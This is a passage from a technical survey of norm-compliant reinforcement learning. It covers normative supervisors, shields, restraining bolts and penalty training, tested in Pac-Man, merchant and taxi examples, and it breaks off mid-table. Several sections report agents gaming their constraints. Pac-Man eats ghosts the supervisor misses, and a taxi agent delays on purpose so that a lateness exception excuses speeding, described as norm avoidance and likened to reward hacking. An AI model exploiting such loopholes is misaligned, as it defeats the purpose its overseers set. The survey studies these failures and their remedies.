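The 2021 tests were smaller, with 100 training games and 100 test games. The hungry policy ate no ghosts in the test games under the vegan norm. At the later rate of 43 per 1,000 games, it would have eaten about four. If each ghost were an independent accident, eating none would happen by chance only about once in 70 tries, so the differently trained policy probably got trapped less often.

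### Why Pac-Man still eats ghosts

When the supervisor found no permitted move, it saved the position in a report. Neufeld and colleagues found that almost all the reports showed Pac-Man trapped between two scared ghosts. In one game, a single ghost trapped him in a dead end. They offer a proof that no other situation can force a violation of the vegan norm, since two ghosts can't block three or four exits. The proof assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit, which is true in narrow corridors. In an open area, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man would be within one cell of two of his possible moves.

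The filter can't prevent these traps because it checks only the next move. Entering a corridor with a scared ghost at each end breaks no norm, and by the time the ghosts are close enough for the rules to apply, every move is forbidden. The same problem arose in the park example, where a filter let the agent walk to the edge of the flowers.

Under the same vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about twice as many ghosts with the hungry policy as with the safe one, because the hungry policy's Q-values still favour moving towards scared ghosts until the filter intervenes.

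Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor detecting the violation. If he and an ordinary ghost enter a capsule's cell at the same time, the capsule makes the ghost scared just before the program checks for a collision, and Pac-Man eats it. The supervisor checks the move earlier, while the ghost is still dangerous, so it does not forbid it.

In response to the reports, the researchers wrote a new rule that kept Pac-Man away from the risky places when a ghost was near. In the 100-game test of the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man had eaten one blue ghost. With the new rule he ate none, but his wins fell from 94 to 87. That drop could easily be due to chance, and in the 1,000-game tests he won slightly more often with the rule than without it.

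Neufeld and colleagues also tried a more ambitious rule, which barred the vegan Pac-Man from the two cells that hold capsules so that no ghost would ever become edible. He ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9% of his games and averaged 28 points.

One reason is that each forbidden cell creates new dead ends where dangerous ghosts can corner him. The other is that the policy doesn't take the rule into account. It keeps recommending a move into the capsule's cell, the supervisor removes that move each time, and the next best choice may be to stop. Pac-Man then waits beside the capsule until the situation changes or a ghost kills him. His best game under this rule scored 1,340 points, close to the vegan maximum of 1,370, so the rule still allows excellent play. When the researchers closed off a whole region around each capsule, he could no longer reach all the dots and lost every game.

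A policy trained under the rule could have learned to go around the capsules. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore also used the supervisor's verdicts during training.

### The same norms in answer set programming

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with answer set programming, in which the programmer describes a problem as a set of rules and a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. They represented norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty, each with a level and a weight. The solver first minimizes the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down, and so on. This works like lexicographic selection between levels and a weighted sum within each level.

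This lets the designer specify that some norms matter more than others, which the lesser-evil score does not. Hatschka and colleagues demonstrated it with a "weak vegan" norm, under which Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. They put the ban on eating the blue ghost at level 3 and the other two duties at level 2, so a Pac-Man caught between the two ghosts should eat the orange one. In 1,000 games he ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under their version of the plain vegan norm.

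They also repeated the original experiments, again with 250 training games and 1,000 test games:

| Norm | Version | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Theorem prover | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Answer set programming | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Theorem prover | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 / 0.790 | 9.8 s |
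| Vegetarian | Answer set programming | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |

The new version's clearest gain is speed, since the theorem prover took about 50% longer. Under the vegan norm, the new version ate 31 ghosts and the original ate 43, but this difference could be due to chance.

Hatschka and colleagues' vegetarian Pac-Man had a slightly higher win rate and average score than the original theorem-prover version had in its 1,000-game test from 2022, when the original won 89.3% of its vegetarian games and averaged 1,344 points. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their Pac-Man won less often because he would rather lose than eat a blue ghost, but the win rate and score they list for the theorem prover match its 100-game test from 2021.

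Both versions are fast enough for Pac-Man. In the vegan tests of 2022, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach a conclusion, and the rare search for a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. But the theory seldom had more than 50 rules, and the agent has to wait for an answer before every move. A car in traffic would need far more rules and might have less time.

The new version still looks only one move ahead. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a duty to keep a child dry. Not splashing the child is easy to check at each step, but the agent may also have to keep the child indoors because rain is coming. They suggest adding a logic of time for duties like this.

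### Shields that look further ahead

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning already had such a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described how to turn a safety requirement, written as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), into a "shield" that stops an agent from violating the requirement. LTL describes sequences of states with operators such as "next", "until" and "always". For example, an LTL formula can forbid an agent from choosing a certain action in three consecutive states, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

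An algorithm builds the shield before the agent starts acting, using the formula and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, as the normative supervisor does, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. In a later version by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm calculates how likely each action is to lead to a later violation, and the shield blocks the risky ones. Such a shield could keep Pac-Man from entering a corridor where he might later be unable to avoid a violation.

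Alshiekh and colleagues used their shields during learning and found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario they tried. By contrast, the Pac-Man that waited beside the capsules was following a policy that was trained without the rule. The main drawback they mention is that the designer needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The supervisor's model is much simpler, because its rules only describe where a ghost could be after the next move.

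The supervisor can't look far ahead because this model is simple, not because of the logic it uses. A program that could predict the ghosts' movements could apply the same vegan rule to positions five moves ahead. The choice between deontic and temporal logic depends on which norms each can express.

### Can temporal logic express norms?

Neufeld and colleagues argue that LTL is a poor fit for norms. A shield enforces the requirement it was built for, while the supervisor works out at every step what is allowed, so its norms can change while the agent is running. They also argue that norms have exceptions, conflict with one another and create new duties when broken, and that LTL cannot properly represent a duty that depends on a violation.

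Three of the supervisor's four designers examined this argument in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They first proved that no LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory" and be true of exactly the histories that comply. If such a formula existed, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it and the negation would always be true. The formula and its negation would then both be true in any history that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

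A defender of temporal logic can reply that a shield doesn't need a formula that means "obligatory". It only needs one that describes the histories in which nobody breaks the norm, a position that Alechina, Dastani and Logan took in 2018. Neufeld and colleagues accept that this works for many norms. An exception simply becomes part of the condition:

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{park}\wedge\neg\,\text{emergency}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{trample}\big)$$

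Writing these conditions by hand would be tedious with dozens of overlapping norms, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that goes through every combination of basic facts, uses SPINdle to check whether it breaks a norm, and adds the bad combinations to a list of states to avoid. The number of combinations doubles with each fact, so 20 facts give more than a million, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training. LTL can therefore enforce norms with exceptions and priorities if another method, in this case defeasible deontic logic, resolves them beforehand.

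Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to handle. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape or hand over the goods. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if attacked must hand over the goods. The merchant can't leave the home area without crossing one dangerous area, but can avoid a second one further on.

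A formula that demands full compliance requires the merchant never to be in danger, so the merchant can't leave home. The duty to hand over the goods has no effect, since it applies only after a violation that the formula rules out. The alternative is to drop the ban on danger and keep only the duty to hand over the goods, but then the most profitable path goes through both dangerous areas. With the normative supervisor, the merchant passed through the unavoidable area, gave up the goods there and avoided the other area.

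Neufeld and colleagues picked the best paths under the LTL formulas by hand because the shielding software wasn't ready, so this comparison is less direct than it sounds. But a single formula clearly fails here because it only sorts histories into compliant and non-compliant ones, so it can't identify the least bad one when every available history breaks the norm.

Defenders of temporal logic can answer by using several formulas. A shield could enforce full compliance where possible and fall back on the weaker formula elsewhere, a combination that Neufeld and colleagues themselves propose to explore. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead gave each norm its own penalty and its own formula in a variant of LTL for finite histories. The merchant lost 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not handing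 over the goods when attacked there. After training, it gave up the goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, as the supervisor's merchant had done.

Exceptions work in a similar way. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting down a tree but got them back if it had no wood yet, so it cut down exactly one tree.

The penalties bring back the difficulty of choosing weights. Neufeld and colleagues set their penalties by trial and error, and a forest with more valuable trees might need larger penalties.

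## Training the agent on the logic's verdicts

The Pac-Man agent that waited beside the capsules had learned its policy without the rule that stopped it from eating them. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes the same problem in a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road. A filter stops the car only when it reaches that road. Because the street leading there is one-way, the car must then either trespass or reverse illegally to find another route. If the car had been trained with the ban, it could have chosen a different route from the start.

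Neufeld's 2022 method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, gives the agent this experience. It uses the supervisor's verdicts as a second reward during training.

### From verdict to penalty

At each training step, the theorem prover only has to settle whether the action the agent chose is forbidden. The second reward is:

$$R_N(s,a)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the logic proves that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

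The agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and another for violations. Q-learning passes penalties back to earlier steps just as it does rewards, so the violation estimate for an action includes violations that follow later. In the park example, a filter that checks only one move ahead let the agent walk to the edge of the flowers. After training, if a first step leads the agent to trample the flowers on its second, the violation estimate for that first step is −0.9, because the penalty of −1 is discounted by one step (γ = 0.9). The estimate for the detour is 0.

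Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. The first is a weighted sum, in which the agent maximizes the task value plus w times the violation value. With γ = 1, w again has to exceed 4 in the park. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already shown that a large enough weight exists whenever some policy is best at avoiding violations from every state.

The second, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ-learning), uses lexicographic selection and ranks avoiding violations above the task.

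Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. Making the penalty ten times larger makes every violation estimate ten times larger, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A designer using TLQ-learning therefore doesn't need to tune the penalty's size. With a weighted sum, the designer still has to find a suitable weight, because a penalty of −10 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of −1 with a weight of 10.

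### Benevolent Pac-Man

The first test used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, one capsule and 11 food pellets. Pac-Man could score at most 599 points without eating the ghost, and 200 more for eating it. The norm was a duty to be "benevolent". Constitutive rules stated that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the duty amounted to the vegan norm. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games, with and without the supervisor filtering its moves:

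| Training | Live filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| TLQ-learning | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| TLQ-learning | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped every violation but made the agent play badly. Training alone barely changed the score and cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth. Combining the two gave the best score, and the agent ate only one ghost, in the kind of collision at a capsule that the supervisor can't detect. The weighted sum and TLQ-learning produced the same policy.

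With training alone, the agent ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, and it should have done better. Nearly all of these violations were avoidable, since the same policy with a filter committed only one. Neufeld's proofs assume accurate Q-values, and 9,000 games may not have been enough to learn them. Pac-Man and the ghost can each be in up to 15 positions, and there are 2,048 possible sets of remaining pellets. That makes about 460,000 combinations, though the game can't reach all of them. If the table of estimates starts at zero, it rates any action the agent has never tried as fully compliant.

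The unconstrained agent's score supports the same conclusion. A norm only removes options, so a perfectly trained agent without one would score at least as high as a benevolent agent. The benevolent agent averaged 448 points and the unconstrained agent only 442, so either the unconstrained agent had not finished learning or discounting made it favor early points over winning.

Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained the agents again. Both went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same number as the agent with no norm. This confirms that the penalty came from the logic, in which the permission overrides the duty.

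### A larger maze

The other environment was a larger maze with two ghosts that could trap Pac-Man between them. Here the agent estimated its Q-values from features instead of storing them in a table. After 300 training games, it played 1,000 test games under a norm that protected both ghosts:

| Training | Live filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
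| Task reward only | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Weighted sum | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that training works better than the filter here, presumably because the agent learns to stay out of traps. But the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could easily be due to chance. The case for using both is stronger, since 21 is about half of 43.

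TLQ-learning is missing from the table because its Pac-Man never moved. With approximate estimates, staying at the start was the only behaviour with no risk of a violation, and the task reward could only break ties.

The agent also failed at first to use its permission to eat the blue ghost. Its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours, so it learned from the penalty for eating the orange ghost to avoid both. When Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. An agent trained on the task alone, with the supervisor filtering its actions, ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones without any change to its features.

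### Restraining bolts

Norm-guided training evaluates one action in one state, so it can't enforce a duty to reach the market before sunset unless the state records when the duty began. A restraining bolt keeps this record. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. The agent learns from its own description of the world, while an authority writes requirements in terms of different features. For example, a requirement may refer to sunset even if the agent's own task doesn't involve the time of day.

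The authority writes each requirement as a temporal-logic formula and attaches a reward to it. An algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. For the sunset rule, the automaton could move to "pending" when the merchant leaves home, to "done" on arrival at the market, or to "violated" if the sun sets first. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state lets ordinary Q-learning handle a reward that depends on the past.

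The original restraining bolts reward the agent when it satisfies a formula. In their 2024 paper on these bolts, Neufeld and colleagues show why this fails for conditional norms. An agent that never goes near a tree satisfies "don't cut down trees" and collects the reward at every step, so it has an incentive to prolong the game.

In one example, a merchant starts in a dangerous area and earns 50 points for gathering a resource, 100 for selling it, and r for every step that complies with a ban on cutting wood. At γ = 0.9, r has to exceed about 103 for the merchant to do better by leaving the wood alone than by taking it. But once r reaches about 60, the merchant does better by staying in the dangerous area, making useless attempts to escape and collecting r each time, so no value of r makes the merchant both obey the ban and leave the area.

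Their normative restraining bolts therefore describe violations and attach penalties to them. An agent that avoids a violation gets nothing extra for lingering. The formulas cover immediate duties and two kinds of duty with a deadline:

| Norm | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| Don't cut down trees | eventually (at tree ∧ cut) |
| After closing time, keep off the grass until morning | eventually (closing time ∧ (not morning until on grass)) |
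| After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | eventually (at home ∧ (not at market until sunset)) |

With a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route. Exceptions, and duties that apply after a violation, work as they did in the earlier tests with the tree and the bandits.

An "eventually" formula stays true once it becomes true, so the automaton needs a reset after each violation. Without one, the merchant forced through the first dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the second, since the penalty would be the same either way.

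Looking up an automaton's next state takes much less computation than running a theorem prover, but each automaton multiplies the number of states the agent must learn over. Three norms, each with a three-state automaton, can make the state space 27 times as large.

### Ranking the norms

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced trial-and-error tuning of penalties with an algorithm that calculates them from a ranking of the norms. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) They tested it on a conflict in which the merchant had to pass through a dangerous area to reach the market by sunset. When the only norm was the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. When the duty to reach the market by sunset was added and ranked first, the merchant crossed the first dangerous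 area but avoided the second, although the second led to more resources.

The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't measure a norm's moral importance. The deadline probably needed a smaller penalty because the sales at the market already gave the merchant a reason to hurry, while the resources beyond the second dangerous area gave it a reason to enter danger. The calculation for these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, which rules out using the algorithm for Pac-Man.

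*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the calculation with a search and the table of Q-values with neural networks. It also drops strict ranking, because a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions above everything else should never leave the garage. The motionless Pac-Man had learned essentially the same behaviour. The search scores each policy on a weighted total. For two ranked norms, the weights are 100 for compliance with the first, 10 for compliance with the second and 1 for the task score, so a large improvement on the second norm can outweigh a tiny loss on the first.

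The experiments used a 5-by-18 maze with two ghosts and two capsules. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The vegan agents ate fewer than one per 100 games, whether trained with DQN, a standard deep-learning algorithm that estimates Q-values, or PPO, another standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

A harder test combined the vegan norm with a conflicting, higher-ranked "hungry" norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100. PPO missed this deadline in under 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost the hungry norm required. DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%.

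A version of DQN that learned from screen images obeyed the vegan norm almost perfectly, but the image-based agents couldn't learn the conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives long after the missed opportunity, so the agent has trouble connecting the two.

The search also takes a lot of computation. For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties and trained five policies for each combination. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with runs of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours for each set of norms.

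Neufeld and colleagues compared their vegan agents with two other methods from 2025, using published figures for the same game. Adam and Eiter's policy fixes use answer set programming to plan how to avoid violations with the smallest change to a policy. Pac-Man ate 0.19 ghosts per game with this method, 0.06 with OFTEN-DEEPRL, which builds such fixes into deep reinforcement learning, and 0.005 to 0.009 with the restraining bolts. The bolts needed more training games, but the other two methods need a model of how the game works. Under the vegetarian norm the results were much closer, with 0.03 violations per game for OFTEN-DEEPRL and 0.02 to 0.05 for the bolts.

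### Filtering, training and doing both

A filter guarantees that the agent won't make a move the logic forbids while a permitted move remains. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the proofs for it depend on Q-values that the agent only approximates. But a trained agent can avoid dead ends that the filter detects too late. Neufeld therefore recommends both training the agent on the norms and keeping the filter on.

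This combination works less well when the norms change, because the agent still plans for the old ones. If the designer adds a ban, the filter enforces it at once, and the agent may get stuck as Pac-Man did beside the capsules. If the designer lifts a ban, the filter allows the act, but the agent keeps avoiding it until it is retrained.

The ranked bolts of 2025 partly solve this problem. The agent keeps separate Q-values for each norm, so the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. In the test, a permission to cut one tree took effect after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. However, the remaining Q-values are still based on the agent's behaviour in training, so the new behaviour may not be the best available. The agent still has to learn any norm that was absent from training.

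Under the 2022 method, when one norm overrides another, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one. This is reasonable for a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but an agent that has made two incompatible promises should have an incentive not to make such promises again.

The method also gives every forbidden action the same penalty, however many norms it breaks. When Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant this way, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first instead of handing over its goods. A live filter would have chosen the lesser evil. In 2024, Neufeld remedied this by counting violations, and the merchant then handed over its goods. Under this approach, the agent first keeps the actions with the best long-term violation estimate, then narrows them to those that break the fewest norms immediately, and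 only then considers the task.

But the long-term estimate still counts each step with a violation once, however many norms it breaks. An agent could therefore prefer one step that breaks five norms to two steps that break one each.

Training also removes the filter's record of its reasoning, because a Q-value does not show which rule led to a penalty. Neufeld suggests running the supervisor again whenever the trained agent commits a violation, to report which norms the agent broke and what else it could have done. This would explain why the action was wrong, but not why the agent learned to choose it.

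## When an agent brings about the exception that frees it from a norm

The merchant in the restraining-bolt experiments could cut down a tree without penalty as long as it had no wood. If it could also throw its wood away, it could do so before cutting down each tree and never break the rule as written. Benoît Alcaraz found a similar trick in an autonomous taxi while testing a system for a 2026 doctoral dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*.

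### Arguing about whether a norm applies

The system, π-NoCCHIO, builds on Neufeld's norm-guided agent but decides in a new way whether a norm applies. Neufeld's theorem prover worked from a single set of rules, while π-NoCCHIO has a separate model for each party with a stake in the agent's conduct, such as the taxi company and the police. These models supply arguments, some of which attack others.

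The norm against stopping on the road is one of the arguments. In the taxi company's model, the argument "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks it, because taxis have to let customers in and out. Other arguments attack this excuse. In the company's model, the excuse fails if the taxi is off duty, and in the police model it fails if the road is fast or there is a parking spot nearby.

To decide whether the norm applies, the system first keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold in the current state. It accepts all arguments that have no attackers, discards the arguments they attack, and repeats this with those that remain. The norm applies if the system accepts it.

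Suppose the taxi stops on a city street beside a nearly empty car park. No argument attacks "parking spot nearby", so the system accepts it and discards "the vehicle is a taxi". The norm now has no attackers, so it applies and the taxi has broken it. On a street with no parking, the system would accept "the vehicle is a taxi" and the norm would not apply. When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can decide which attack counts.

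The system makes this check after each action, in the state the agent has reached. It returns −1 for each applicable norm that the agent isn't complying with. The agent learns its violation estimates, Q_V, from these signals and learns Q_R from the task reward. It then selects actions lexicographically, ranking Q_V above Q_R.

Alcaraz keeps the two separate because a large enough task reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. Cancelling the reward after a violation wouldn't work either, because multiplying a negative reward by zero would improve it, and two violations would be punished no more than one.

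The calculation takes only about 6 milliseconds for 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks. The agent needs the parties' models only during training, so the taxi company can keep its arguments private afterwards. Investigators can reconnect the models if there is an accident.

### A taxi on a small grid

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger to a building and loses 1 point per step, or half a point if it drives fast. It can pick up the passenger on the road or, for 5 points less, at a parking spot. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road.

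Two exceptions depend on the time of day. A taxi in service may stop on the road if no parking is near, but it is off duty in the morning and at night. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. Each game lasts at most 60 steps, and evening begins after step 15.

In the basic version, Taxi-A, the trained agent scored 77 points without a violation, two short of the maximum of 79 possible while obeying the norms. The agent's state gives the time only in blocks of five steps, so it doesn't show when the morning is about to end. The agent lost the two points by taking a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

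Taxi-C tests whether a person can overrule the arguments. There is a 10% chance that the speeding norm stays in force even if the taxi is late, and the agent's state includes this instruction. Alcaraz observed that the trained agent obeyed the override, but reports no final score. An intruder could use the same feature to switch norms off, so the dissertation suggests putting the most sensitive norms beyond the operator's control.

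### A margin of tolerance

Alcaraz's alternative to strict lexicographic selection, called δ-lexicographic selection, also keeps actions whose violation estimate is within a margin δ of the best one. The dissertation illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Q_V (violations) | Q_R (task reward) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

The strict rule chooses a. With δ = 0.3, the threshold is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so a and c pass and b doesn't. The agent then chooses c because it has the higher task reward of the two. It has accepted an expected 0.2 violations, such as a one-in-five chance of a single violation, in return for 5 points. A margin of 1 would also let b pass, and the agent would choose it.

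The effect appears in Taxi-D, where a small piece of pavement offers a shortcut across the grid. With δ = 1, the taxi cut across the pavement, committing one violation but earning more reward. The strict agent took the longer route. (The dissertation describes it as staying "on the pavement", evidently by mistake.) Alcaraz doesn't report how many points the shortcut saved.

A margin also keeps small estimation errors from determining which of several equally compliant actions the agent chooses. Neufeld's thresholded method uses a fixed cut-off for this purpose. The cut-off set by δ moves with the best available action, so the agent still has some choice when every action leads to a violation.

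But δ limits each decision, not the whole trip. Suppose a route passes three pavement shortcuts in a row. Taking each one adds one expected violation compared with going round, so a taxi with δ = 1 takes all three. A designer who wants at most one violation per trip would have to record past violations in the state or limit the total, as a constrained Markov decision process does on average.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst violation estimates. In the example the gap is 1, so a 10% margin puts the threshold at −0.1 and only action a passes. If a fourth action that would cause ten violations is added, the gap grows to 10, the threshold falls to −1, and the agent chooses b. The agent becomes more willing to break the norm because of an option it would never take.

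In a related paper, Alcaraz and Ceci use two settings, reluctance and prudence, to move an agent between purely utilitarian and purely deontological behaviour. Based on four test scenarios, they argue that the agent needs both.

### Waiting for evening

Taxi-B has the same norms as Taxi-A but a different task reward. Steps without a passenger carry no penalty, and the agent receives 50 points for a pickup on the road or 45 for one at the parking spot, so it still has a reason to pick up passengers. Early in training, the agent discovered pickups on the road, then learned to avoid them because they violated a norm. Its reward fell until it found the parking spot. The final policy scored 140.5, the highest score possible without a violation.

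The agent reached this score by staying away from the passenger until evening, when lateness would excuse speeding, and then driving fast. The exception was meant for taxis that had fallen behind, but the agent had deliberately caused its own delay.

The trick gained the agent only about 4.5 points, or 3% of its total score. The score of 140.5 is consistent with a pickup at the parking spot (45), a delivery (100) and nine fast steps (−4.5). At the legal speed, the agent would have lost 9 points on the same steps. In Taxi-A, it would have lost more points through a long wait than it saved by speeding. A small change to the task reward was therefore enough to make the loophole worth using, even though the norms hadn't changed.

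The usual measures also did not reveal the problem. The taxi had a perfect score and no violations, and the supposed optimum of 140.5 depended on the loophole. Alcaraz noticed the problem by looking at what the agent did.

Alcaraz describes a similar case from earlier work by Neufeld and colleagues. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. Since he earns points for eating ghosts, he has an incentive to walk up to the orange one so that the exception lets him eat it.

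### What counts as norm avoidance

Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance. Deontic logicians have discussed it since the 1990s, but it had received little attention in reinforcement learning. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) presented several remedies and a set of test cases, which the dissertation develops.

The definition depends on a distinction between non-compliance and violation. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what a norm forbids, but this is a violation only if no exception applies. A taxi that speeds because it is late doesn't comply with the speed limit, but it commits no violation. Non-compliance under an exception counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two justifications:

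- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent brought about the exception while pursuing a goal by compliant means, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without doing so.

As printed, the definition requires both justifications, which would make nearly every use of an exception unacceptable. The explanation after it and the test cases show that either one is enough.

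The definition therefore covers more than deliberate tricks. A car may have permission to drive on the pavement when a fallen tree blocks the road. But driving on the pavement still counts as norm avoidance if the car could have taken another street, even though it did not cause the blockage.

Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent does well on an imperfect measure of its task but poorly on the task itself. The boat that moved back and forth over one arrow tile earned reward without finishing its lap. The taxi delivered its passenger, but in the wrong way. The two problems can occur together or separately.

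This distinction is less sharp if the violation signal counts as part of what the agent optimizes. That signal is also an imperfect measure of what the people behind the norm wanted, and the taxi did well on it while defeating its purpose. The separate name still helps designers know where to look, because norm avoidance requires a norm with exceptions and so can't occur under, for example, a flat ban on speeding.

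Designers could try to write better exceptions. In Taxi-B, they could add the argument "the taxi caused its own delay" and let it attack "the taxi is late", so that the speed limit would still apply to a taxi that had dawdled. However, the arguments come from the current state, so the state would have to record how the taxi spent its time. The designer would also have to think of the loophole in advance. Alcaraz doesn't expect careful drafting to be enough, because programmers have overlooked conceptual flaws such as integer overflow many times.

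### Who caused the exception?

The remedies need a way to tell whether the agent is responsible for an exception. The agent learns another set of Q-values, Q_D, which estimate whether an exception will arise. A value of 0 means that none will, and −1 means that one certainly will. The agent is responsible for the exception if it takes action a in state s when some other action x would have made the exception less likely:

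$$Q_D(s,x) > Q_D(s,a)$$

Suppose a tram may exceed its speed limit only when it is behind schedule. Q_D is 0 if the tram leaves on time and −1 if it waits at the stop to collect more passengers. A tram that waits is therefore responsible for being late. When an obstacle already blocks a car's only road, Q_D is −1 whatever the car does, so the car isn't responsible.

An exception usually lasts for many steps, and ordinary Q-learning would add a −1 for each one. A longer route would then look worse than a shorter one, and the agent would seem responsible merely for choosing the longer route. Alcaraz therefore changed the update so that Q_D records whether an exception arises, not how long it lasts.

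Under this test, responsibility depends on what the agent could have done, not on why it acted. The test can be strict. In Taxi-B, a taxi counts as late only if it has a passenger in the evening, so at an evening pickup it could always have prevented the exception by leaving the passenger behind. It is therefore responsible for the exception, whether it had been idling all day or had just come on duty.

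The test also sets no minimum for how much an action must raise the chance of an exception. If one street has a 2% chance of being blocked and another has a 1% chance, a car that takes the first counts as responsible for any exception that a blockage creates. Noise in the learned estimates could also make an agent count as responsible. A margin like δ might help, though Alcaraz doesn't include one in this test.

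### Three remedies and six cases

All three remedies use lexicographic selection and put avoiding violations first. They differ in what they rank between violations and task reward:

| Remedy | Order of priorities |
|---|---|
| Lex | Violations; non-compliance the agent excused by its own doing; task reward |
| Lex-C | Violations; non-compliance the agent excused by its own doing; reaching goals; all other non-compliance; task reward |
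| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but with an exemption for exceptions that arose in pursuit of another goal |

Lex stops the tram from speeding after it has made itself late. Lex does nothing about the car with a free street nearby, because the car didn't cause the obstacle. Lex-C selects the more compliant of two ways to reach a goal, so it makes the car take that street. Lex-O (for "opportunist") also lets an agent benefit from an exception that the agent created for a good reason.

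Alcaraz built the test cases from three yes-or-no questions. Did the agent cause the exception? Is there a fully compliant way to reach the goal? Does the agent have another goal that it can reach only by causing the exception? Two of the eight combinations make no sense, because an agent can't cause an exception that already exists. The remaining six became small decision problems, each with a story:

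| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a blocked road, no other route | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car on a blocked road, longer route available | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy agent that may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than it needs | Use what it needs and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
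| The same agent, which can also share energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tram that may speed only if late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
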